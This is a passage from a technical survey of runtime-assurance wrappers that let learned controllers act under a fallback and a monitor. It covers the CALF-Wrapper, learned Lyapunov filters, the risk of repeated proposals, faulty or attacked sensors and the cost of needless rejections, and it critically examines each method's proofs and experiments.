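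These advantages require a plant model. If the model is wrong, the monitor may indicate that V is falling when it is rising, whereas the difference between two commands can be computed without a model. Wintz and colleagues note that stability survives sufficiently small disturbances, but they leave a full analysis of disturbances and noisy measurements to future work. Lu and Mo's theorem covers persistent noise, but only for linear plants.

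Neither method directly enforces a limit on the state, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Wintz and Sanfelice address this in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers* by replacing the Lyapunov function with a barrier function, which certifies that the fallback keeps the plant's state inside a permitted set. The wrapper again uses adjustable thresholds to switch between the fallback and the untrusted controller, and it keeps the state in that set throughout.

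## Letting a learned function decide: the CALF-Wrapper and a learned Lyapunov shield

Engineers need a plant model to build the Lyapunov and barrier functions in the last few wrappers. Reinforcement learning produces a similar function as a by-product. It trains a policy, which turns each state into a command, to maximize reward. Many methods also train a critic, a neural network that estimates the total reward from a given state onwards under that policy, with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is a penalty for being far from a target, the critic's estimate is very negative far away and rises towards zero as the plant approaches, so it resembles a Lyapunov function with its sign flipped.

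The CALF-Wrapper uses a critic to choose between the learned policy and a fallback. A more recent design learns a Lyapunov function and uses it to change the command itself. The CALF-Wrapper's main guarantee holds even if its critic is wrong, while the other design's guarantee depends on the learned Lyapunov function being correct.

### Accepting the policy when the critic reaches a new best

CALF stands for "Critic as a Lyapunov Function". An earlier CALF agent, described in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024), had to satisfy Lyapunov-like conditions every time it updated its critic, and a fallback took over when no update could satisfy them. In May 2025, Malaniya and colleagues removed this constrained optimisation of the critic. Their wrapper takes an already trained policy and critic and needs no plant model.

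The wrapper stores v_best, the best critic value so far in the run, which starts at the critic's value for the initial state. At each step k, it computes the critic's value v(x) for the current state.

- If v(x) is at least v_best + ν, where ν is a fixed margin above zero, the wrapper sends the policy's command to the plant and raises v_best to v(x).
- Otherwise, it makes a random draw. It sends the policy's command with probability ρ(k) and the fallback's command the rest of the time.

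The random draws prevent a small dip in the critic's value from immediately removing a good policy. The probabilities of these draws must have a finite sum, so they shrink to zero. Malaniya and colleagues use ρ(k) = pλᵏ, where p is the initial trust in the policy and λ, a number below 1, sets how quickly that trust decays.

Suppose the one-variable plant has a policy with the destabilising gain of -2.5, a fallback with a gain of -0.7 and a critic whose value is -|x|, with ν set to 0.1 and no random draws. From x = 1, the fallback acts first and halves the state. Since 0.5 is a new best, the policy acts next and moves the state to -0.65. The fallback then brings it to -0.325, another new best, so the policy acts again. After the policy has acted four times, v_best is about -0.07. The critic's value can't exceed zero, so no state can beat v_best by 0.1, and the fallback alone brings the plant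 to rest. With the earlier command check, the same policy gain kept the state cycling forever.

### Why a bad critic does not break the first theorem

The first theorem is the guarantee described earlier, that the wrapper brings the plant to a set of goal states with probability at least 1 - ε if the fallback alone does so from every starting state.

The proof shows that, with probability 1, the policy acts only finitely many times. Every new best raises v_best by at least ν, and the critic's value has a finite ceiling, so the number of new bests is at most the gap between the ceiling and the initial value, divided by ν. The probabilities that a random draw lets the policy act have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, only finitely many draws do so, with probability 1. After the policy's last action, the fallback acts alone, and its guarantee holds from whatever state the policy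 left the system in.

This argument doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. It would hold even for a network with random weights, as long as the network's output had an upper bound. But the critic does affect what happens before the last handover. In the example above, a critic that starts at -1 and cannot exceed zero allows at most ten acceptances. If a bad critic led to all ten in a row, the state would grow from 0.5 to 6.9 before the fallback brought it back. With ν = 0.01, there could be 100 acceptances, and the state could pass 100 billion. The theorem would still hold, because the fallback would bring the state below 1 in 37 more steps.

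No real plant has a fallback that works from a starting state of 100 billion. The assumption that the fallback succeeds with probability at least 1 - ε from every starting state is also so strong that, for any ε below 1, it implies success with probability 1, provided the fallback has no memory and the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time. A run that never reached the goal would pass forever through states from which the fallback still had a probability of at least 1 - ε of succeeding. By Lévy's zero-one law, a standard result in probability, such runs have probability zero.

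If the one-variable plant has the earlier actuator limit of 1, no fallback can meet the assumption, because nothing can recover the state from beyond 5. Four accepted commands in the wrong direction can take it there from 0.5. A Simplex monitor would block the last of them, but the CALF-Wrapper checks the critic's value for the current state, not the command the policy is about to send.

The record v_best also never decreases. If a gust knocks a pendulum over late in a run, the policy can help lift it again only on a rare random draw until the state's value exceeds the best from before the gust. Resetting v_best would let the policy help sooner, but the proof would then need a limit on the number of resets.

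### Overshoot and arrival time

The second theorem limits how far the plant can move away on the way. It assumes a fallback with a known bound β. If the fallback starts at distance d, the distance after t steps stays below β(d, t) for the whole run with probability at least 1 - ε. The bound grows with d and falls to zero as t increases.

It also requires the critic to be continuous and the states that score above any given level to form a bounded set. A network whose output levels off far from the training data could fail the second condition. The wrapper must also turn off the random draws whenever the critic's value is below its initial value.

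The policy then acts only in states that score at least as well as the start, and those states form a bounded set. The theorem also assumes a limit on movement per step, so one step can take the plant only a limited distance outside that set. The fallback's envelope bounds the motion after that. A bad critic can make the resulting bound on overshoot very large by giving high scores to distant states, but it can't remove the bound.

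According to the 2025 proof, the overshoot bound holds for the whole run with probability 1 - ε. But each time the fallback takes over, it has a new chance of leaving its envelope. If that chance is 1 per cent and the fallback takes over 20 times, the risk of leaving the envelope at least once could reach 18 per cent.

The claimed arrival time has a different problem: the proof limits how many steps the plant spends away from the goal, but not when the last of them occurs. It gets this limit by multiplying the maximum number of policy actions by the number of steps the fallback needs to recover from each. The fallback might hold the plant inside the goal set for a thousand steps while the plant drifts slowly to a state with a higher critic value. The policy would then act again and could push the plant back out. In the 2026 version, Malaniya and colleagues bound the maximum distance from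 the goal only over a prescribed time interval.

### Tests on a pendulum and a cart

Malaniya and colleagues tested the 2025 version on two simulated tasks. One was to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The other was to swing up a pole attached to a cart and stop the cart near the centre of its track. Both fallbacks combined a rule based on the pendulum's energy with a controller that reacts to position error and its rate of change. Malaniya and colleagues don't prove that these fallbacks succeed from every state, and couldn't for the cart task, because the simulation ends if the cart moves more than 5 metres from the centre.

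The policies and critics were trained with a common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, and saved early, midway and late in training. Each test used 30 random starts, with ν = 0.01 and λ = 0.9999.

| Initial trust p | Reaching the goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every run, at every stage of training | Better than the fallback alone, but below the other settings midway and late |
| 0.5 | Some misses early and midway | Poor early, then above p = 0 |
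| 0.95 | Some misses early and midway, none late | Close to the policy's own throughout |

With λ = 0.9999, the probability of accepting the policy's action hardly falls during a test. Over the longest runs, which lasted 1,000 steps (20 seconds), a starting probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.86. In such a run the policy acts in at least 90 per cent of steps on average. It would take about 121,000 steps, or 40 minutes, to be 95 per cent sure that the last random acceptance had passed. Malaniya and colleagues attribute the misses to test runs that were shorter than the theory requires. The perfect score late in training with p = 0.95 therefore mostly reflects a good policy.

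The results with p = 0 are better evidence for the wrapper, because the fallback succeeded even when the policy had barely trained. Still, 30 successes in 30 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

Malaniya and colleagues also claim that their analysis shows the wrapper preserves or improves the policy's performance. Neither theorem involves reward, and with p = 0 the wrapper reduced reward somewhat once the policy was good. In the 2026 version, they added comparisons with constrained reinforcement learning, which builds the restrictions into training, and they report that the wrapper attained the highest possible goal-reaching rate in their experiments.

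### A filter built on a learned Lyapunov function

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, let a learned function change the command. Their main test uses a simulated two-joint robot arm. A Slotine–Li controller, a standard adaptive design with its own Lyapunov proof, estimates the arm's unknown properties as the arm moves and computes the joint torques. That proof requires the unknowns to enter the arm's equations linearly, which rules out effects such as some kinds of friction. A reinforcement learner therefore adds a correction of up to 10 newton-metres, and a filter adjusts the total.

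The filter uses a learned function V(x) = x'P(x)x. A neural network computes P(x) in a form that guarantees V is positive everywhere except at zero. The filter must also make V fall fast enough:

dV/dt ≤ -αV

where α sets the rate. For an arm, dV/dt equals a + b'τ, where τ is the list of torques, a is the rate at which V would change with no torque, and b measures how strongly each torque affects V. If the proposed torques satisfy the condition, the filter leaves them alone. Otherwise it computes the excess, s = a + b'τ + αV, and sends

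τ - (s/|b|²)b

Like the command-correcting filters described earlier, this makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, but it has only one constraint, so it needs no numerical solver.

The size of the change is s/|b|, so an excess of 0.1 needs a change of 0.1 if |b| is 1, but a change of 100 if |b| is 0.001. If b is zero, no torque can affect V at that moment, and the condition holds only if V falls fast enough by itself. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the filter always has a solution if and only if V falls fast enough by itself at every state where b is zero.

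If it is true, V shrinks exponentially while the arm stays in the region the proof covers, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the arm stays there. With the paper's typical constants, V can fall steadily while the length of the state vector grows to about 316 times its initial value.

### A large gain at one payload and losses at most others

Cirrincione and Fagiolini had the arm follow a smooth path while holding payloads of up to 1.5 kilograms. With normal friction, the average tracking errors over five runs, in radians, were:

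| Payload (kg) | Slotine–Li alone | With the learner and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 22.103 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 3.602 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 |
| 0.6 | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 |
| 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.723 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 |

With a 0.4-kilogram payload, the learned system cut the error by 53.2 per cent. From 0.8 kilograms upwards, it increased the error by 20 to 40 per cent, both at normal friction and at five times normal. With no payload and normal friction, the error was equivalent to more than three full turns of a joint. At 0.2 kilograms with high friction, the paper reports the error as both 0.917 and 0.272, so it is unclear whether the system helped.

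All these payloads were within the training range. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the losses with heavy payloads to too few heavy examples in the 49 episodes used to train the version they tested. They say the policy did best near the centre of the training payloads, which they put at 0.4 kilograms. But the five payload groups they sampled average 0.74 kilograms, so their explanation doesn't fully explain the result.

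They trace the instability that occurs without a payload to the filter. Where the gradient of V is close to zero, b is too, and dividing by |b|² turns rounding errors into large torques. Turning the filter off whenever |b|² was below a small threshold reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it, so they suspect the policy also contributes.

Rounding may not be the filter's only problem. The filter can reduce the torque to zero with a change as large as the proposed torque, so it needs a larger change only when V would fall too slowly without torque. If b is also tiny, torque can barely make V fall faster. The system is then close to a state where no torque satisfies the filter's condition, which would be a fault in the learned function that better arithmetic would not fix.

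A separate test at 0.4 kilograms with normal friction measured what each part contributed. The learned policy without a filter reduced the error by 5 per cent, and adding a filter based on a conventional Lyapunov function made no difference. A filter based on the learned function increased the reduction to 41 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from the filter, which was meant to catch the policy's mistakes.

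That 41 per cent came from a filter with no allowance for errors in the arm's model. The stability proof for an imperfect model adds a safety margin to the condition, equal to the largest gradient of V times the largest model error. With a margin of 0.5, the system tracked 6 per cent worse than Slotine–Li alone. Cirrincione and Fagiolini's cautious upper bound on the gradient is about 600, so even a margin of 0.5 covers a model error of less than 0.001. The proof covers the version that performed well only if the model is almost exact.

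A wrong learned function can do more damage here than in the CALF-Wrapper, where a bad critic can only select the wrong one of two controllers, and only a limited number of times. With a bad V, the filter can keep producing torques that neither the policy nor Slotine–Li produced. The limit of 10 newton-metres applies to the policy's correction before the filter, and the formula doesn't limit what the filter adds. Engineers could also limit the total departure from the Slotine–Li torque after the filter. This would prevent extreme corrections, but the limited torque might no longer make V fall.

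However, a correct V guarantees more than the CALF-Wrapper's first theorem does. It gives a rate of convergence and bounds the state at every moment, not only in the long run.

Changing the policy can also make the learned function less useful. In simulations of a seven-joint industrial arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini found that V adapts to the policy that generates its training data, and the filter then resists departures from that policy. When they continued training from an earlier V, the filter intervened in about 70 per cent of steps whatever reward they used. Training V from scratch reduced this to 36 per cent, and they recommend doing so whenever the task or reward changes. Needing to retrain V removes much of the wrapper's appeal, because a wrapper is supposed to stay the same while the learner changes.

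### How far engineers can check a learned Lyapunov function

Training checks V only at sampled states, but a proof requires the condition to hold everywhere in a region. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) therefore adds a verification step after training. Its method is designed to certify that the state settles near the target, which earlier approximate checks could not do.

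Cirrincione and Fagiolini give a formula for extending a check on random samples to a whole region. The formula can't be right as stated, because with unlimited samples it would imply that the largest violation is no greater than the average one. A bound based on the largest sampled violation could work, but it would need very dense samples. Halving the distance between samples takes about 1,000 times as many samples for the two-joint arm, which has ten state variables, and about 34 billion times as many for the industrial arm, which has 35. Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that their formula gives engineers no useful information beyond ten variables.

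Using the critic as the Lyapunov function would avoid learning a new one, but even an exact critic may not be a valid one. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, illustrate this with the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and a cost of x² + u² at each step. The discount factor γ sets how much the next step's cost counts relative to the present one. The optimal policy stabilises the plant only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, the optimal gain is about -0.62, and the state grows by 38 per cent at every step. This is optimal because the discount shrinks future costs faster than they grow.

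Long and colleagues correct the critic by adding a second neural network to it. They also relax the condition on V, requiring only that a weighted average of V over the next several steps be below its present value. In the example, the usual one-step test can prove stability only for γ above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.62, and longer averages bring it closer to the true limit of 1/3.

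They first applied the method to already trained policies. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for a pendulum and all 1,000,000 for a cart with a pole. Both tests left out a small region around the target, because learned policies often settle near it but not exactly on it. The cart result makes it very likely that the condition fails in less than 0.001 per cent of the sampled region, but a policy might still return repeatedly to a small patch where it fails.

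To get a full proof, Long and colleagues trained new controllers and Lyapunov functions together, then checked them with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output over whole ranges of states. They verified three plants this way, the largest a simplified quadcopter with six state variables. Averaging over three steps rather than one enlarged the verified region for a pendulum from 42.9 to 89.6 units of area, but verification took longer. The larger region still covers only 16 per cent of the area they examined, and the figure for the quadcopter is about 4 per cent.

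These proofs need the plant's equations. They also guarantee less about the path the state takes than an ordinary Lyapunov function does, because V can rise for a few steps and the state can temporarily leave the verified region. A wrapper that has to enforce operating limits would need to check them separately.

If the system's equations are unknown, nobody can verify the learned function at every state without further assumptions. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, instead watch for violations during operation and use them to retrain both the policy and the function. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, with a learned barrier function meant to prove that the drone avoided collisions. Before the repair, the drone was in a safe state 94 per cent of the time. The barrier function also had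 to meet a condition on how its value changes, but it did so only 45 per cent of the time. It was therefore a poor guide to whether the policy was safe, and a filter that enforced its condition would often have corrected harmless commands.

After retraining, the drone was in a safe state 99.1 per cent of the time, and the function met the condition 90.7 per cent of the time. Retraining only on states where the drone had become unsafe raised the safe share to just 96.6 per cent, so checking the barrier function helped even though it was often wrong. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired policy, and they note that retraining could in principle make it worse.

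## Repeated proposals and faulty measurements

A monitor that relies on a learned function or a random simulation has some chance of accepting an unsafe command. Engineers can make that chance small for each command, but the overall chance grows each time the untrusted controller tries again after a rejection. Many planners work this way, generating a batch of candidates and using the first one that passes.

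Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts any given unsafe command with probability α, and its errors are independent. It rejects k unsafe commands in a row with probability (1 - α)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 - (1 - α)ᵏ

If each test has a probability α = 1% of wrongly approving an unsafe action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 tries is about 63 per cent. Wan and colleagues give an example in which the test of each action uses a separate noisy measurement. The same would apply to a robot choosing among blocked corridors, each with its own sensor. If each sensor independently reports "clear" by mistake 5 per cent of the time, even a planner that isn't malicious, trying the corridors in turn, gets approval to enter a blocked one with probability 40 per cent for ten corridors and 92 per cent for fifty.

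### Dependent errors and learning from rejections

If one measurement error drives every test, so that they all fail together or not at all, 100 tries are no riskier than one. At the other extreme, no two tests ever fail together and their error probabilities add up, so with α = 1% and 100 tries, a wrong acceptance is certain. Engineers who don't know how the errors depend on each other can guarantee only that the risk over k tries is at most kα.

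A learner can also choose its next proposal after seeing a rejection. The limit of kα still holds if the learner sees only "rejected" and the plant doesn't move between tries. Because the learner stops at the first acceptance, every earlier answer is a rejection, so it could have listed its proposals in advance. But if it can also see the monitor's measurement, it may be able to work out which unsafe command the monitor would accept and propose that one first. The risk then depends on whether the monitor would accept any unsafe command at all, regardless of the number of tries.

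Wan and colleagues prove that, whatever the learner does, the probability that it gets an unsafe proposal executed is at most the probability that the monitor's approved set contains an unsafe command. A learner that knows the true state and the approved set reaches this limit by picking an unsafe command whenever the set contains one. A command is "unsafe" here if it might leave the plant in a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. Some of these commands would do no harm, so controlling the whole set is necessary for preventing unsafe acceptances but not always for keeping the plant within its limits.

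### Putting the risk into the state estimate

The remedy is to make the estimate of the state the only uncertain part of the check.

1. From the measurements, the monitor calculates a set C of possible states. With probability at least 1 - Γ, C contains the true state at every step of the run.
2. The monitor treats a command as acceptable only if it is safe from every state in C.
3. It decides this by a fixed calculation with no random draws. If no command qualifies, the fallback takes over.

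Once the monitor rejects a command, it now rejects every repeat until new measurements change C. As long as C contains the true state, every command the monitor could accept is safe, so additional attempts don't add risk. The monitor only needs to check the proposed command, not list all the acceptable ones.

The one-variable plant with the actuator limit of 1 is recoverable while the state is below 5 in size. If the sensor reads 4 and can be wrong by up to 0.4, C runs from 3.6 to 4.4. A command u moves the plant from 4.4 to 5.28 + u, so the monitor accepts only commands below -0.28. A monitor that treated the reading as exact would accept any command below 0.2. If the true state were 4.4, a command of 0.1 would then move the plant to 5.38, which is unrecoverable.

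Designers can easily make C too small. For 13 state variables with independent errors, separate 95 per cent intervals contain all the true values only 51 per cent of the time. Widening each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations raises that to 95 per cent. C must also contain the true values throughout the run. For one variable with independent Gaussian errors, an interval of ±2.58 standard deviations covers a single step with 99 per cent probability, but covering all of 1,000 steps with the same probability requires about ±4.42.

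C must also remain valid whatever the learner does. A hard limit on measurement error meets this requirement, but a statistical limit calibrated on runs with one learner may not, because a different learner can take the plant to states where the estimate is less accurate.

### The risk ledger

Wan and colleagues keep a risk ledger, which lists each way the guarantee can fail and adds up the probabilities:

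probability of breaking a limit ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that C ever fails to contain the true state. Each ε is the chance that the acceptance calculation at one step approves a command that isn't safe throughout C, and η is the chance that the fallback's design-time certificate fails. If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero and the bound is Γ + η. With Γ = 1% and η = 0.1%, the risk over the whole run is at most 1.1% for any learner. If the monitor instead used a random simulation with ε = 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, the bound would exceed 1 and be useless.

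The theorem requires the no-bypass rule described earlier, and the limits Γ and η must hold for every learner. The certificate must show that the plant stays within its limits if every accepted command is safe and the fallback takes over the rest of the time. The sets of commands must also meet a technical condition, which always holds if the list of possible commands is finite. Nothing the learner reports may loosen the check. For example, skipping the check whenever the learner reports high confidence would void the guarantee.

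Simplex is the special case in which C contains only the true state, so Γ is zero and only η remains.

No acceptance rule can make up for measurements that don't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the probability of any measurement result differs by at most δ between them. Wan and colleagues prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

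where ᾱ is the risk of approving an unsafe command in the second state and β is the chance of rejecting the good command in the first. If δ is 0.1 and engineers allow a risk of 1 per cent, the monitor must reject the good command at least 89 per cent of the time. They can avoid this only by showing at design time that the dangerous state cannot occur, or by using commands that are safe in both.

### Simulations with uncertain estimates

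Wan and colleagues report no experiments. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) tested a related idea in simulation. Its filter computes a recoverable region for the position estimate and its uncertainty together. It enlarges each obstacle by κ standard deviations of the estimate and allows for the worst correction, within a similar limit, that new measurements could make.

In one test, a controller flew a simplified quadcopter towards a goal with an obstacle in the way, 2,000 times for each filter. With a filter that treated the estimate as exact, the quadcopter collided in 70.8 per cent of runs because the filter intervened too late. The new filter reduced this to 1.55 per cent with κ = 2 and to none with κ = 3. In another test, a car measured its position from a beacon that became less accurate with distance, and the new filter reduced collisions from 61.3 per cent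 to none. A fixed safety margin large enough for the worst uncertainty also prevented every collision, but it overrode the steering in 49 per cent of time steps, compared with 29 per cent for the new filter.

This guarantee is too weak for a ledger because it doesn't limit the risk over a whole run. With κ = 3, the vehicle is outside the obstacle with probability at least 98.9 per cent at any given moment, if the estimation errors are Gaussian and the filter is given their correct size. In a pursuit test with this setting, 2.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision when the initial uncertainty was smallest. That doesn't contradict the theorem, but it exceeds the 1.1 per cent that a reader might take as the risk per run.

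### How many sensors can fail

C can be small only if the sensors determine the state. In the earlier two-variable plant, x₂ feeds into x₁ at every step, so two consecutive readings from a sensor for x₁ determine both variables. A sensor for x₂ alone can't determine x₁, because x₁ never affects x₂. Engineers call the plant observable with the first sensor and unobservable with the second.

Collecting more data does not help if the sensors measure the wrong things. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with 13 state variables in which engineers choose measurements to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones as well as possible. About eight measurements were enough to test the limit that mattered for restarting a hot machine, but no number of them could certify the restart, because the chosen measurements missed part of the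 state on which that limit depended. Moving 0.23 per cent of the measurements to a different type of scan fixed this, and certification then took 127 measurements.

Faulty sensors make the problem harder, because a wrong reading has no known error limit. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, considers a monitor that knows at most q sensors are unreliable, but not which ones. Their readings can be wrong by any amount. The monitor lets the learner act until the state leaves a trigger region inside the recoverable region. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can keep the plant safe for every learner exactly when

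the plant stays observable after removing any 2q sensors

This result assumes a known linear plant, no measurement noise, no switching delay and a fixed set of unreliable sensors. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the learner can drive the plant in the direction the remaining sensors miss.

The number is 2q rather than q because the monitor must identify which sensors are faulty. If two sensors measure the same quantity and read 1 and 4, either could be the faulty one. A third sensor resolves the ambiguity. Tolerating q faulty sensors therefore takes at least 2q + 1 sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) likewise shows that no method can always reconstruct the state once half the sensors are corrupted. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes methods that can succeed beyond half, but only under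 further conditions, which a worst-case guarantee cannot assume.

Counting sensors isn't enough to check the condition either. Suppose the two-variable plant has two sensors for x₁ and three for x₂. Removing both x₁ sensors makes the plant unobservable, so these five sensors don't meet the condition even for q = 1. Adding a third x₁ sensor would meet it for q = 1.

However, the monitor may not need the whole state. If the only operating limit is on x₂, any one of the five sensors can supply what the monitor needs, though the x₁ sensors need successive readings to do so. The monitor can therefore do without any four sensors, which means it can tolerate two faulty ones. Al-Eryani found similar gains in a model of a mobile network with six cells in a ring, where the state is the load on each cell. Six sensors relied on reports from users' phones, and two were counters inside the base stations,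 which Al-Eryani treats as trustworthy. The monitor could tolerate one faulty sensor if every cell had a load limit, two if only one cell did, and three if the limit applied to the total load.

Trusted sensors help much more than extra unreliable ones. If the trusted sensors make the plant observable by themselves, the monitor can tolerate faults in all the others. In the network model with a limit on every cell, adding a third trusted counter achieved this, so all six phone-based sensors could be faulty. Engineers would have to calculate where to put the counters, since two in neighbouring cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring.

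A yes-or-no test of observability can mislead when engineers fit the plant model to data. With a model fitted to 400 samples, the test reported that the network could tolerate three faulty sensors instead of one, because small model errors made invisible directions look faintly visible. Al-Eryani therefore uses a margin γ, which measures how strongly the remaining sensors respond to a change in the quantity that has a limit. To leave the learner in command whenever that quantity is below τ₀, with a trigger at τ, the margin must satisfy

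γ ≥ 2v/(τ - τ₀)

where v limits the total noise in the readings that the monitor uses. Doubling the noise doubles the margin needed.

### When the sensors leave two possible states

If the observability condition fails, the monitor can still track every state that fits the readings and act on the worst one. In Al-Eryani's simulation, such a monitor kept the largest load deviation to 0.58, against a limit of 1. With a monitor that relied on a single wrong state from the same set, the deviation reached 52.9. The set-based monitor works from past readings, so it has to project its set forward to the present. Without that step, the deviation reached 18.5.

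With a set-based monitor, faulty readings can keep the fallback in control for as long as they make a dangerous state look possible. Al-Eryani says that safety holds unconditionally with this monitor, but the proof shows only that the monitor switches to the fallback in time. Safety also depends on what the fallback does when the state is uncertain. Suppose two sensors on the one-variable plant read 4 and -4, and no earlier reading settles which is right. If the fallback sends -1 and the true state is -4, the plant moves to -5.8 and can no longer be kept safe. The monitor therefore needs a fallback that works from every state in the set, which the certificate in Wan and colleagues' theorem must establish, among other things.

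### Earlier proofs that assume exact measurements

The Simplex monitors and the command-correcting filters all treat the measured state as exact. If the reading could be off by 0.4, the set-based test would make the one-variable monitor switch at a reading of 2.93 instead of 3.33. A monitor that simulates the fallback would have to simulate it from every state in C, and a filter would need one correction that works for all of those states. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) build a filter of this kind for neural networks that estimate the state from sensor data. Their software calculates guaranteed limits on the estimate for a given range of input errors. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) objects that requiring one command to be safe for a set of states can make obstacle avoidance overly conservative.

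The monitor of Wintz and colleagues checks whether a Lyapunov function V is falling. V can't fall at the target, so once C includes the target, no command passes the test there. The proof could then no longer show that the plant comes to rest at the target, only that it stays nearby.

The monitors based on a shared Lyapunov function or a waiting time depend less on measurement because they check the gain or the clock, not the state. An imprecise reading cannot make them accept a bad gain, but it still disturbs the command. With a gain of -1.2 on the one-variable plant, a reading that is off by up to 0.4 can leave the state up to 0.48 from zero. The CALF-Wrapper's limit on the number of accepted actions also still holds, because the critic's value has an upper bound even when its input is wrong. However, the wrapper's fallback must still reach the goal using the same imperfect readings.

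Lu and Mo limit the difference between two commands calculated from the same sensor reading, so the monitor always knows that difference exactly. Small measurement errors have the limited effect described earlier, but the cost bound fails if a sensor can give arbitrary readings. If the plant is stable by itself and the fallback sends no command, however, the bound holds even when every sensor is faulty, because the limit M then applies to the whole command.

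## What caution costs: how often the untrusted controller is overruled

A monitor that allows for larger measurement errors rejects more commands, including some that would have done no harm. Widening any other safety margin has the same effect, whether it covers disturbances, modelling errors or a slow fallback. If the margins are too wide, the fallback flies the aircraft most of the time and the learning controller provides little benefit.

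### Four measures

Engineers can measure the cost of caution in several ways:

- utilisation, the share of time during which the untrusted controller is in command
- the number of switches, since each one can jolt the plant
- false rejections, meaning rejected proposals that would have been safe
- the loss in performance compared with the untrusted controller running alone, when that controller is in fact good

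Utilisation can fall without any change in performance. Suppose the one-variable plant, with its actuator limit of 1, is at state 4 and the untrusted controller has the good gain of -1.2. The controller computes a command of -4.8, but the actuator delivers only -1. A monitor that switches at 3.33 would already have handed control to the fallback, which also sends -1.

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes software for testing switching rules. The user supplies a simulated plant, the two controllers, the forbidden states and a rule. The software runs the scenario and reports utilisation, the number of switches, the computing time per decision and the distance to the forbidden states. It also reports the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide if none of them changed course.

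All of these come from the record of a single run. To count false rejections, engineers must also simulate each rejected command from the state in which the monitor rejected it. To measure the loss, they need a second run without the wrapper. This is easy in simulation, but on real hardware it would mean running the untrusted controller without protection.

Utilisation also depends on when the wrapper returns control to the untrusted controller. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) argue in *SOTER* that earlier wrappers had no principled way of doing this. Their drone wrapper returns control once the state enters a stricter safe region. When they flew two untrusted controllers without a wrapper, both worked for most of the mission and went wrong in only a few manoeuvres. A wrapper that kept the fallback in command after the first rejection would exclude such controllers from most of the flying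 they do well.

### Three reasons for needless rejections

A weak fallback, a loose model of uncertainty and a conservative certificate can each make a monitor switch too early. The one-variable plant with the actuator limit of 1 shows how much each can matter. As before, the monitor checks only the current state.

| Situation | States the monitor treats as recoverable | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
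| Best fallback, exact model, exact region | Below 5 | 3.33 |
| The fallback can use only half the actuator's range | Below 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Engineers allow for disturbances of 0.3, but there are none | Below 3.5 | 1.83 |
| Engineers use the ellipsoid method with a fallback gain of -0.7 | Up to 1.43 | 0.36 |

The last row is the most wasteful. A gain of -0.7, with its output limited to the actuator's range, could recover the plant from any state below 5, but the monitor switches almost ten times earlier than necessary.

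A waiting rule can keep the untrusted controller overruled for longer. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot had to stay with its fallback for 12.45 seconds after a switch. On a gently curving path, the monitor never switched, and the robot averaged 0.543 metres per second. On a square path, the sharp corners triggered the fallback. At its average speed on the curving path, the robot would cover nearly seven metres before the untrusted controller could return.

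### Choosing the rule that maximises utilisation

In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) look for the switching rule that uses the untrusted controller as much as possible without ever letting the system enter a forbidden state.

Two small examples show why the usual rules are inadequate. Each involves a plant with three states: rest, excursion and forbidden. The fallback keeps the plant at rest, and the untrusted controller moves it from rest to excursion.

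In the first example, both controllers take the plant from the excursion to the forbidden state. A rule that accepts any command whose next state is permitted will accept the excursion, and after that the plant can't avoid the forbidden state. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path from the excursion to the forbidden state could be longer than the look-ahead.

In the second example, the untrusted controller returns from the excursion to rest, but the fallback still leads from the excursion to the forbidden state, so a Simplex monitor rejects the excursion. Utilisation is therefore zero, although using the untrusted controller at every step would be safe.

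That last claim depends on knowing what the untrusted controller will do during the excursion. If the controller updates itself then and no longer returns the plant to rest, the plant cannot be recovered. The optimal rule therefore gives up the guarantee that holds for any untrusted controller. Engineers who wrapped an adaptive controller this way would have to find a new rule after every update.

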